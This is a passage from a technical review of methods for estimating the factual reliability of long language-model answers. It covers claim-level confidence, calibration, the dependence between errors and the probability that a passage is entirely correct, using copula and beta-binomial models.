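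The high correlations may even depend on the dependence. Suppose a score tells us exactly how accurate the model is on each subject, the $\theta$ of the beta-binomial model, but nothing about individual claims. Its correlation with factual precision is then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

For 24 claims, roughly the number in these biographies, the formula gives a correlation of 0.93 if $\rho$ is 0.2 and 0.75 if $\rho$ is 0.05. If $\rho$ is 0, passages differ in precision only by chance, and the correlation is 0. A score that also distinguishes true claims from false ones could exceed the formula's value. Still, shared causes make passages differ in precision, and those differences are much of what a passage score can predict. This might also help explain the lower correlations for science and geography. Those questions cover the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each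 category, so the models may know them more evenly.

A correlation also tests whether a score rises and falls with precision, not whether its value is right, so halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* includes a method that ranks passages well but is poorly calibrated. It computes confidence in a claim only from further answers that support or contradict the claim, and ignores those that don't mention it. For biographies by Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average of these confidences had a rank correlation of 0.71 with factual precision but a calibration error of 36 percentage points. Averaging a simpler measure, the share of all further answers that support the claim, gave a rank correlation of 0.80 and a calibration error of 6 points.

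The best score for ranking can also differ from the best-calibrated one when a system combines the probabilities of the tokens within a claim. On SALT's exact-answer tasks, Amit and colleagues found that adding up the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens ranked units best, but other functions gave better calibration. Adding log-probabilities produces the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, so a product can be useful for ranking even when it shouldn't be read as a probability.

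### What a test of all-correct probability would need

To find out which rule serves the lawyer, an evaluator would have to label each passage 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. The evaluator could then check whether about 80% of the passages that score 0.8 are free of error. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, would penalise both poor calibration and a failure to separate error-free passages from the rest. The evaluator should also compare the rules on passages of similar length, because long passages have lower products and usually more errors, so the product could look informative merely by reflecting length.

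Such a test needs enough error-free passages. In the biographies by GPT-4o, 79% of the claims were true and the average biography had 24 claims. If errors were independent, only about one biography in 290 would be entirely correct. Clustering of errors would raise that share, perhaps considerably, but an evaluator might still need shorter passages or more accurate models to collect enough passages with and without errors.

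The labels must also be far more accurate than a test of factual precision requires. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 50, independently of its other mistakes. Average precision would hardly change, but the judge would have only a 62% chance of labelling a flawless 24-claim passage as flawless. Current automatic judges are probably less accurate than even that. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck a sample of claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had labelled, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of them. Gemini had rejected half of the sampled claims, so the agreement rate for ordinary passages could differ.

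Missed claims also matter more for a minimum or a product than for an average. In a manual check of 15 passages, the splitter extracted 410 claims and missed three. Those three would barely change an average, but they could leave an unchecked error in as many as three of the 15 passages.

### Telling passages apart and finding errors inside them

Researchers often choose a confidence method by its AUROC, which compares the confidences of true and false claims in pairs. *Pooled AUROC* uses pairs from anywhere in a collection of passages. *Within-passage AUROC* uses only pairs of claims from the same passage. Amit and colleagues call the two versions macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC.

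The Maren biography has five true claims and three false ones, which makes 15 pairs of one true and one false claim. The false claims with confidences of 0.3 and 0.2 rank below all five true ones, which gives ten correct pairs. The false doctorate, at 0.8, ranks below two true claims and ties with a third, which adds 2.5. The within-passage AUROC is therefore 12.5/15, or 0.83. An editor who checked the claims from the least confident upwards would find two errors first, then check two true claims, and reach the false doctorate fifth or sixth.

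Pooled AUROC directly measures little of the editor's task, because very few of its pairs come from the same passage. In a collection of 500 biographies of similar length and precision, only about one pair in 500 does. A method that only distinguishes well-known subjects from obscure ones can score well on the other pairs. Conversely, if a method shifts the confidences in each passage up or down together until they average 0.7, the order within each passage is unchanged and the editor loses nothing, but the mean is useless as a passage score because it is the same for every passage.

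Bouchard and colleagues' figures for science and geography show how far the two abilities can diverge. The table compares two methods of measuring confidence. *Entailment* measures how strongly the model's further answers support a claim. *Question answering* turns the claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how rarely the answers contradict each other.

| Model | Entailment: pooled AUROC | Entailment: passage correlation | Question answering: pooled AUROC | Question answering: passage correlation |
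|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

For every model, entailment separates claims better, but question answering gives the better passage score. For Llama-4-Maverick, the average entailment score is almost unrelated to the passage's precision. On the biographies, however, entailment is better at both separating claims and scoring passages.

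Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging the claim scores may compound their noise. That could only be part of the answer, because noise that differs from claim to claim tends to cancel in an average. The noise would have to shift the scores across a whole passage in the same direction, which omission could do. If an answer about a mountain picks out unusual but true details, the further answers may not mention them, and all the entailment scores will be low. Asking directly about each detail avoids the problem. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the pattern in the table.

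Within-passage results can be weak even for current models. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, and many had a within-passage AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. These figures come from the SALT tasks, not from factual claims, and most of the confidence measures use token probabilities, so the range may not apply to biographies scored by agreement between answers. Models that reasoned were more accurate than otherwise identical models that did not, but their AUROC was about 23% lower, so an editor would have less help in locating the remaining errors.

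In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied the probability a model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. They covered eight ways of choosing tokens and six benchmarks, in subjects including mathematics, medicine and programming. Within a benchmark, answers with a higher probability were usually more likely to be correct, especially for models that had been trained further after their initial training. But among repeated answers to the same prompt, the relationship was often weak, and negative about as often as positive.

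The benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so the result doesn't transfer directly to factual precision. But it is a reason for caution about generating ten biographies of Maren and keeping the one with the highest score. The correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 compare biographies of different people, and a score can correlate that well by reflecting how much information the model has about each person. That is the same for all ten biographies of Maren, so the correlations don't show whether the score can pick out the best one. Testing that requires labels for several passages about each subject.

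### Calibrating the passage score itself

A developer can use labelled passages to convert any passage score into an estimated probability that the passage is entirely correct, so the scoring rule doesn't have to give the right probability itself. The developer groups the labelled passages by score, finds the share in each group that are entirely correct, and reports that share for new passages with similar scores.

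In the beta-binomial example with 20 claims at 0.9 each, the product is 0.12, the minimum and the mean are both 0.9, and 46% of passages are free of error. Calibration replaces all three scores with 0.46, because the labels it uses already reflect the dependence between claims. After calibration, the original value of a score no longer matters, only how well the score separates reliable passages from unreliable ones.

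The correction holds only for passages like those in the labelled set. If the passages grow to 100 claims, the mean is still 0.9, but the model gives a probability of only 0.25 that every claim is true. The developer must therefore group passages by length as well as by score. The relationship can also change with the subject matter or the language model. For example, the same average of entailment scores that tracked precision closely in Llama-4-Maverick's biographies was nearly useless for its answers about science and geography.

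Estimating the share of error-free passages also takes a lot of work. If 46 of 100 passages in a group are error-free, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction. Someone has to check 2,000 claims to get that estimate, and the labels must be accurate enough to identify a flawless passage.

Most published work on calibrating passage scores targets something other than the probability that every claim is correct. *Calibrating Long-Form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows answers to be partly correct and compares the distribution of correctness with the distribution of confidence, according to *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*. *Atomic Calibration* itself targets factual precision. For biographies written by Llama3-8B-Instruct, it found a calibration error of 37 percentage points for the best of four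 whole-answer scores, compared with 6 for the best average of claim confidences. These are errors before any correction using labelled passages, which the paper leaves to future work.

Grouping also loses the ranking of items within a group, because they all receive the same value. On SALT, Amit and colleagues found that grouping confidences in this way gave the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried but made the ranking worse. A developer who needs both good calibration and good ranking can report the calibrated value and sort by the original score.

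## Claim scores that take the preceding text into account

The rules in the last section can be applied to any list of confidences, but scoring methods estimate different probabilities. A score can be the probability that a claim is true given only the user's question, given the preceding text as written, or given that all the earlier claims are true. These probabilities can differ widely when a claim depends on an earlier one, and only scores of the third kind can be multiplied to give the probability that all the claims are true.

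### A root claim and three follow-ups

Suppose a model writes biographies of obscure chemists. Each biography gives the university where the chemist earned a doctorate, then the supervisor, someone the chemist met there and a prize the thesis won. The first claim is the root, and it is true in 80% of the biographies. Each of the other three claims is true with probability 0.95 if the root is true and 0.1 if it is false. Given whether the root is true, the three are independent of each other.

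Given only the question, a follow-up has a probability of $0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.1=0.78$. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities gives

$$0.8\times 0.78^3\approx 0.38.$$

The chain rule uses the probability of each claim given that all the earlier ones are true:

$$0.8\times 0.95^3\approx 0.69.$$

Doubt about the doctorate lowers all four factors in the first product but only the first factor in the second. Lowering only the first factor is correct because a passage with a false root claim has already failed the lawyer's test.

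Conditioning on the prefix as written doesn't solve the problem, because a reader who sees "Vienna" still doesn't know whether it is true. The probability that a follow-up claim is true therefore remains an average over both possibilities. The wording may carry some information, since biographies that name Vienna may be right more often than those that name Graz. If it carries none, the average is again 0.78.

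| What the score takes as given | Score of a follow-up | Mean of the four scores | Product of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| The prefix as written, without a hint | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| All earlier claims being true | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The expected factual precision is 0.79 and the probability that all the claims are correct is 0.69. No single row gives both values. If a developer lowers the follow-up scores from 0.95 to 0.78, the mean of the scores matches the expected precision, but their product no longer matches the all-correct probability.

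Checking the root claim first is far more useful to the editor, because the result changes the probability of all three follow-ups from 0.78 to either 0.95 or 0.1. Sorting by marginal probability, lowest first, would put the follow-ups just before the root, which is at 0.80, so the editor needs a different way to rank claims.

### Why the continuation of an error looks confident

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, and a model normally continues a false statement as smoothly as a true one. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Unconditional Truthfulness* from Gemma 7b, a small open model. They asked for the most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States, and the model gave a wrong answer beginning with "Spanish". It assigned that first token a low probability but every later token a high one, so the average over the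 answer was misleadingly high.

Chakrabarti measured the same effect over many passages, using the entropy of the next token. Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ summed over the candidate tokens, is zero if one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 just before the first false claim, rose to 1.39 on that claim's first token, and then settled at 0.63. In the four models he examined, half of the rise disappeared within one token. Some of the rise may be unrelated to error, since entropy probably also increases where a true claim introduces a name or a date.

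He then tested *semantic entropy*, which is computed from the meanings of answers instead of their tokens. The original method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. To apply it to a claim, Chakrabarti sampled 25 more answers to the same prompt and had a separate program sort them into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. High entropy means that the answers disagree about the claim, which should be a warning that it may be false. The table covers only false claims.

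| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, false claims directly after another | Number of first false claims | Number directly after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The warning was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim, although there were almost four times as many of them. Chakrabarti concludes that a detector using only the model's own probabilities misses the errors that a first error leads to.

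The difference is clear, but its cause is less so. The 25 answers all start from the prompt and don't contain the original error, so the error cannot explain any confidence they show. A more likely cause is that many of the answers don't mention the later false claims, which may be more obscure details. If 24 answers don't mention a claim and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17, the same as if 24 supported it and one contradicted it. The share of answers that support the claim would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.96 in the second.

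The two groups of claims may also come from different subjects. A passage with ten false claims in a row contributes one first error and nine followers, so the followers come disproportionately from subjects the model is often wrong about. The table also has no figures for true claims, so it cannot show how well semantic entropy would separate followers from true claims.

### Asking about each claim again

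Agreement across samples also fails when every sample repeats the same mistake. Fan and colleagues designed *interrogative uncertainty quantification* (IUQ) for this case. The model first writes several answers to the prompt, and $S(c_i)$ is the share of them that support claim $c_i$. The model then turns each claim into up to three questions and answers each question three times. While answering, it sees the original request but not the passage.

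Next, the model estimates how strongly those answers contradict the passage's claims up to and including $c_i$, from 0 to 100%. The claim's *faithfulness*, $F(c_i)$, is one minus the average of these estimates. A low value means that the model's answers tend to contradict the passage when the model answers without seeing it.

IUQ then spreads each claim's unfaithfulness to the claims after it, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

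$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1-F(c_j)\big)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

The published uncertainty score is $U(c_i)=S(c_i)\cdot W(c_i)$.

Fan and colleagues report $S$ and $F$ for a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer whom Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct described as an Irish architect. All 11 claims were false. The table below shows the method applied to the first five. Since the paper gives no value for $\lambda$, the calculation uses 0.69, which halves the influence of a claim with each step.

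| Claim | $S$ | $1-F$ | $W$ | $S\cdot W$ | $(1-S)\cdot W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Byrne is an Irish architect | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2. He pioneered green building | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 3. He was born in Dublin in 1950 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 4. He founded Baxter Byrne Associates | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 5. The firm's work is sustainable | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

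For claim 3, $W$ is $0.42+0.60/2+0.83/4=0.93$, so more than half of its penalty comes from the two claims before it.

The printed formula cannot be right as a measure of uncertainty. Claim 4 has less support than claim 1 and a larger penalty, both of which should make it more doubtful, but its $U$ is less than half as large. This happens because $S$ rises with agreement while $W$ rises with unfaithfulness. $U$ doesn't work as a measure of confidence either, because $W$ and therefore $U$ are 0 when every sample supports a claim and neither it nor any earlier claim contradicts the model's separate answers.

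Reversing one factor, as in the last column, puts the claims in the order the paper describes. The confidence $S\cdot e^{-W}$, which falls as the penalty grows, gives the same order. The reported results presumably come from a version with the direction corrected, but the paper doesn't specify which. None of these versions is a calibrated probability, and $W$ can exceed 1.

### How much the questions and the spreading contribute

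Fan and colleagues tested IUQ with six models on 50 biographies and 50 topics from the LongFact collection. Averaged over the models, IUQ had an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for plain claim entailment, which is $S$ alone. IUQ did better for every model on both sets, by 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points.

For four of the models, they also changed the kernel, the function that spreads unfaithfulness to later claims.

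| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim entailment | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| Questions, no spreading | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| Questions, exponential decay (IUQ) | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| Questions, linear kernel | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| Questions, running total without decay | 0.812 | 0.727 |

Most of the gain comes from asking the questions, which adds 2.4 points on biographies. The exponential kernel adds another 0.7, nearly all of it from one model, Gemma-3, and makes no difference for GPT-4o. The running total, which penalises the fortieth claim as much as the second for an error in the first, did worse on biographies than plain entailment. That fits the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues falsified the opening of a biography and found almost no effect on the rest. A rule that lowers every score after an error will mostly lower the scores of claims unrelated to that error.

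To show that the direction matters, Fan and colleagues ran another control that compared the answers with the claims after $c_i$ instead of those up to $c_i$. The average AUROC on biographies fell from 0.864 to 0.846, which they take as confirmation that models invent later claims to fit earlier ones. But the control also left out $c_i$ itself, and the drop could be due solely to no longer checking whether the answers contradict the claim being scored. A better control would compare the answers with $c_i$ and the later claims.

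The evidence has two further limits. Fan and colleagues treat the claims as independent when they compute confidence intervals for a related measure, the correlation between scores and labels, although thousands of the claims describe the same 50 people. They also report no within-passage AUROC, so some of the improvement may come only from distinguishing familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

The Byrne example also shows how rough the contradiction scores are. When asked for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated "architect" as 50% contradictory to the claim that he is an Irish architect, although the two agree. All three answers were wrong, so the questions revealed the model's uncertainty but not Byrne's actual profession, and a model that confidently answered "architect" each time would have passed.

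### Learning how doubt carries over

Asking and judging extra questions is slow, and IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method of Jiang, Ruan and colleagues. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues instead correct the token probabilities with a small trained model. They call the method *trainable attention-based dependency* (TAD), and it starts from the same sum as the root-claim example:

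$$p_i=a_i\,p_{i-1}+g_i\,(1-p_{i-1}).$$

Here $p_i$ is the overall probability that token $i$ is correct, $a_i$ is the probability that it is correct if the previous token was correct, and $g_i$ is the probability that it is correct if the previous token was wrong. If $a_i=0.95$, $g_i=0.1$ and $p_{i-1}=0.8$, then $p_i=0.78$.

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the language model's own token probability as $a_i$, reasoning that the model generates each token as if the preceding text were correct. This is a strong simplification, because a token probability also reflects choices of wording, such as "doctorate" or "PhD". The model doesn't supply $g_i$, so they learn it from data. They generate answers to questions with known reference answers and label a token correct if it appears in the reference, sometimes adjusting the label by how closely the whole answer matches the reference in meaning. They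 then solve the equation for $g_i$ to get the training targets.

A linear regression predicts $g_i$ from the two probabilities and the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Once fitted, the regression adds about 0.1% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers add 340% to 460%.

The tests of TAD covered nine datasets and three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much the average quality of the answers improves when a system discards the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 means discarding at random and 1 means always discarding the worst answers first. On one-sentence news summaries by Gemma 7b, TAD scored 0.38 and the best competing method scored 0.06. On short trivia questions, where little earlier text could contain errors, the plain probability of the answer scored slightly higher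 than TAD, at 0.81 against 0.77.

TAD learns from labelled answers and its competitors don't, so some of its advantage must come from the labels. To test whether the labels explained all of it, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a regression to predict correctness directly from the attention weights, without TAD's formula. The regression did well but TAD did better, which suggests that carrying doubt forward helps. TAD's advantage also depends partly on familiar data. When the correction for Llama 3 8B was learned from other datasets, its best score on the news summaries fell from 0.35 to 0.11, though that still beat the competing methods.

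TAD's main weakness for long passages is that it carries doubt only from one token to the next. Rearranging the formula gives $p_i=g_i+(a_i-g_i)\,p_{i-1}$, so a change in one token's score is multiplied by $a_i-g_i$ at every step. With the values above, this factor is 0.85, so only 4% of the change is left after 20 tokens. The model may write more than 20 tokens between naming the university and naming the person Maren met there. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that real text depends on more than the previous token and suggest a larger trained model as a remedy.

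A successor needs no labels. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that a few of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights, usually look strongly at the preceding token but do so less when the model makes something up. When Llama-3.1 8B wrote that Henry VIII holds a falcon in his portrait, attention in one such head dropped sharply at "falcon". The correct answer was gloves and a dagger. Their method, RAUQ, selects one head in each layer and computes

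$$c_i=\alpha s_i+(1-\alpha)\,w_i\,c_{i-1},$$

where $s_i$ is the token's own confidence, $w_i$ is that head's attention to the previous token, and $c_{i-1}$ is the previous token's combined score.

In tests on 12 datasets, RAUQ did slightly worse than trained methods on the data those methods had learned from and much better on other data. Removing either the attention weights or the term for the previous score often made the results substantially worse.

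Even so, RAUQ doesn't necessarily track errors from claim to claim. For models trained to follow instructions, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. Since attention weights cannot exceed 1, at most 10% of the previous token's score carries over, and at most 1% remains after two tokens. For base models, which have not had that training, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so at most 80% carries over per token and 11% remains after ten. RAUQ also gives one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show which claim is false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) replaces attention to the previous token with average attention to all earlier tokens, including the prompt. Distant text can then affect the score directly, but a plain average doesn't single out the one earlier claim that matters.

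*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trains a module to estimate, from the model's internal signals, the probability that a claim is false given the prompt and the entire answer, including the text after the claim. That text can be informative, for example if the model later contradicts itself. But these scores are still conditioned on the text as written, so they cannot be multiplied either. The same holds for TAD's corrected probabilities. Their target in the root-claim example is 0.78, so they can be averaged, but multiplying them would count the same doubt repeatedly.

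### What a claim loses outside its passage

IUQ belongs to an older line of work that checks claims separately from the text they came from. Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, generates verification questions from a draft and revises the draft based on the answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, object that such revision takes extra computation and does not make the model better at judging its own uncertainty. They train a model to list self-contained claims, with a confidence for each, before it writes any prose. A system then drops the claims whose confidence is below a threshold, and the model writes the answer from the rest.

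Liu and Wang's training raised the share of true claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, but it did not improve the confidences for those biographies. Calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, although AUROC rose on the two other test sets for which they report it. Listing claims before writing prose doesn't make the ratings independent either, because the model generates the list in order, with the earlier entries in its context.

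All these methods work best when a claim makes sense alone. "She met Orth there" doesn't make sense alone, and rewriting it to name the person and place can repeat an earlier error. If the passage wrongly has Maren earning her doctorate in Vienna, the rewritten claim is that Maren met Orth in Vienna, which is false even if she met him at the university she really attended.

The question can also assume the claim it should test. "Where did Maren meet Paul Orth?" assumes that they met, and a model may answer "Vienna" every time because both are connected with the city. The answers would then agree with a claim that they met in Vienna, even if they never met. "Did Maren ever meet Paul Orth?" avoids the assumption, but a model that tends to answer yes could still confirm a meeting that never took place.

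Some questions have several acceptable answers. In the Byrne biography, one claim named an invented architecture award. When asked separately what award Byrne had received, the model named two different gold medals. It rated these answers only 20% to 40% contradictory to the passage, because a person can win more than one award. The claim's faithfulness was therefore 0.72, the highest of the 11 claims. Only its low support across samples (0.2) counted against it.

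Asking about each claim separately also cannot reveal a true claim that doesn't belong in the passage, such as Orth's profession, or a biography that blends two people, such as Dick Hanley's. In a calculation or an argument, a line such as "so the total is 42" may mean nothing without the lines before it.

A question can include the preceding claims as assumptions. For "Assume that Maren took her doctorate in Vienna. Did she meet Paul Orth there?", the correct probability of a yes is the 0.95 that the chain rule needs. Without the assumption, it is the 0.78 that belongs in an average. For the fortieth claim of a biography, though, the assumption would have to include 39 earlier claims, several of them probably false. Whether a model's answers under such assumptions would be calibrated is an open question, and ordinary labels could test it only on passages whose first 39 claims are all true.

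## Modelling the claims jointly

A joint model assigns a probability to every combination of true and false claims in a passage. From these we can calculate the probability that every claim is true, the probability of any given number of errors, and the probability that one claim is true after someone has checked another. But 20 claims have about a million combinations ($2^{20}$), far too many to estimate separately, so joint models have to make assumptions about how the claims depend on each other.

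### Two types of passage

Suppose a language model knows 80% of its subjects well and gets each claim about them right with probability 0.98. For the other 20%, the probability is 0.58. Within each type of passage, the claims are independent. Any single claim then has a marginal probability of $0.8\times 0.98+0.2\times 0.58=0.90$, and the all-correct probability for 20 claims is

$$0.8\times 0.98^{20}+0.2\times 0.58^{20}\approx 0.53.$$

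Passages have two errors on average, but the number varies widely. About 80% of passages have at most two errors, 19% have five or more, and only 1% have three or four. An editor who sets aside time for two corrections per passage will usually have enough, but about one passage in five will need far more.

The editor can also use the model to interpret a spot check. If the editor checks one claim at random and finds it false, the probability that the passage is about a well-known subject falls from 0.8 to $0.8\times 0.02/0.10=0.16$, and the probability that any other claim is true falls from 0.90 to $0.16\times 0.98+0.84\times 0.58\approx 0.64$.

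| Result of the spot check | Subject well known | Any unchecked claim true | Expected errors among unchecked claims | All unchecked claims true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.0 of 20 | 0.53 |
| One true | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.4 of 19 | 0.59 |
| Five true | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.4 of 15 | 0.73 |
| One false | 0.16 | 0.64 | 6.8 of 19 | 0.11 |
| Four true, one false | 0.61 | 0.82 | 2.7 of 15 | 0.45 |

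Each true claim multiplies the odds that the subject is well known by about 1.7 (0.98/0.58), and each false claim divides them by 21 (0.42/0.02). Offsetting one false claim therefore takes about six true ones.

The update should be smaller if the false claim was already doubtful. Suppose the editor checks an obscure detail that is true with probability 0.6 for well-known subjects and 0.1 for the others. Finding it false lowers the probability of the ordinary claims to only 0.84.

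When one claim is false, the two-type model also lowers the probability of all the other claims equally. This is right if the error comes from ignorance of the subject, but wrong if it affects only related claims. In the example of the doctorate and its three follow-ups, a false doctorate lowers the probability of each follow-up to 0.1, but the claim about the chemist's birthplace may be as reliable as before.

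### Giving each passage its own accuracy

Random-effect models replace the two types with a continuous range. Passage $j$ has a hidden shift $u_j$, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With logit standing for the log-odds, a simple version is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1\mid u_j)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(p_{ij})+u_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the confidence of claim $i$ in passage $j$. A developer fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ to claim labels grouped by passage. For a new passage without labels, the all-correct probability is the product of the claims' probabilities at each value of $u$, averaged over the distribution of $u$. Checking a claim changes that distribution by the same rule as in the two-type model. The beta-binomial model is a relative that ignores the individual confidences.

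Each passage supplies only one draw of $u$, so having many passages matters more for the fit than having many claims per passage. The model must also refit the confidences, using $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a claim has a probability of 0.90 in a typical passage and $\sigma$ is 1.2, its average probability over all passages is only 0.85, because the probability falls more in bad passages than it rises in good ones.

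Chakrabarti fitted a model of this kind to claim labels, a regression with a separate baseline for each passage, but he did not use it to calculate the probability that a passage contains no errors.

The main danger is assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of accuracy across subjects. A beta-binomial model with the same mean (0.90) and within-passage correlation (0.28) as the two-type model gives almost the same probability that all claims in a 20-claim passage are correct, 0.54 compared with 0.53. For 100 claims, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.11. They differ because the beta distribution includes some subjects on which accuracy is very close to 1, while accuracy in the two-type model never exceeds 0.98. A model that correctly predicts the share of error-free short passages can therefore be badly wrong about long ones.

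### Keeping the confidences and adding a correlation

A copula is a function that combines marginal probabilities into a joint probability. It suits a developer who already has calibrated confidences, because it leaves them unchanged. In the Gaussian copula with one shared factor, each claim has a hidden variable

$$Z_i=\sqrt{r}\,U+\sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_i,$$

and the claim is true if $Z_i\le\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$. Here $U$ is common to the whole passage and $\xi_i$ belongs to claim $i$ alone. All of these are independent standard normal variables, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Whatever the value of $r$, $Z_i$ is also standard normal, so claim $i$ is true with probability exactly $p_i$. If $U$ has the value $u$, the claims are independent, and the all-correct probability is again an average of products:

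$$P(\text{all true})=\int\prod_i\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\sqrt{r}\,u}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)\varphi(u)\,du,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

The parameter $r$ is the correlation between the hidden variables, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation. It is larger than $\rho$, the correlation between the labels. For claims that each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, a $\rho$ of 0.20 requires an $r$ of about 0.42. The probability that 20 such claims are all correct is then 0.43, close to the beta-binomial's 0.46. A developer who mistakenly entered 0.20 for $r$ would get 0.28.

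The copula can also have a different correlation for each pair of claims. If the hidden variables for Maren's two medal claims have a correlation of 1, the variables are identical. The dated claim has the lower confidence, so whenever it is true, the undated claim is also true, as logic requires.

Estimating the correlations is harder. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, and the next biography contains different claims, so the developer would have to make the correlation depend on features that recur across biographies, such as whether two claims come from the same sentence or mention the same person.

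*Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) contains a fitting procedure, designed for a set of language models answering the same prompt, that a developer could adapt. Each model's estimated chance of success on that prompt is its marginal probability, and one table of correlations applies to all prompts. The procedure estimates each correlation from the outcomes of one pair of models, choosing the value that makes those outcomes most probable. It then estimates the ensemble's chance of success from 2,048 random samples.

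No preprint appears to fit a copula or beta-binomial model to the claim labels of long answers, or to use a random-effect model to score them. How well any of these models would predict error-free passages is therefore unknown.

### What several models on one question can teach

Most tests of copulas for correctness in language models concern several models answering one question, not several claims in one passage. The same mathematics applies to a passage if its claims are treated like the models' answers to a question, but the correlations measured between models don't apply, because models that share training data are related in a different way from claims about the same person.

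Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the one-factor copula to explain why adding models to an ensemble eventually stops helping. If every model has accuracy $a$ and every pair has latent correlation $r$, the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{r}}\right).$$

With accuracy 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.5, the error rate does not fall below 12% however many models are used. Applied to claims, the same formula gives the share of very long passages in which most claims are false. If every claim has a confidence of 0.9 and $r$ is 0.42, that share is about 2.5%. If the claims were independent, it would be zero.

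Turkmen and colleagues report that simulations from their copula capture the errors of real models well. Predicting how often every model fails at once is a harder test, and in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the copulas tested clearly underestimated this rate. All 67 models compared were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A one-factor Gaussian copula fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and one with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. The Clayton copula, which allows stronger dependence in extreme cases, predicted only 2.6%. Replacing the tetrachoric correlation of the labels with the ordinary one lowered the one-factor prediction to 0.16%.

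The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. But the gap widened steadily as Chen tested larger random subsets of the models, from no gap for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for the full set. He attributes it to a small group of problems on which all the models fail. Such a group adds little to the correlation between any two models but makes up nearly all the cases in which all 67 fail.

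In passages, the corresponding group for the lawyer's question is the subjects on which the language model makes no errors. In an earlier example, these made up 64% of subjects, and claims about the rest were true with probability 0.72. Claims had a marginal probability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.20, so the Gaussian copula fitted to them gives a probability of 0.43 that 20 claims are all correct and 0.20 that 100 are, whereas the true probability is 0.64 in both cases.

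Correlations can also change with the form of the task. When Chen gave models 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, there was almost no question that all of them got wrong. When the answer options were removed, there were ten. A correlation fitted to biographies might likewise be wrong for legal summaries by the same language model.

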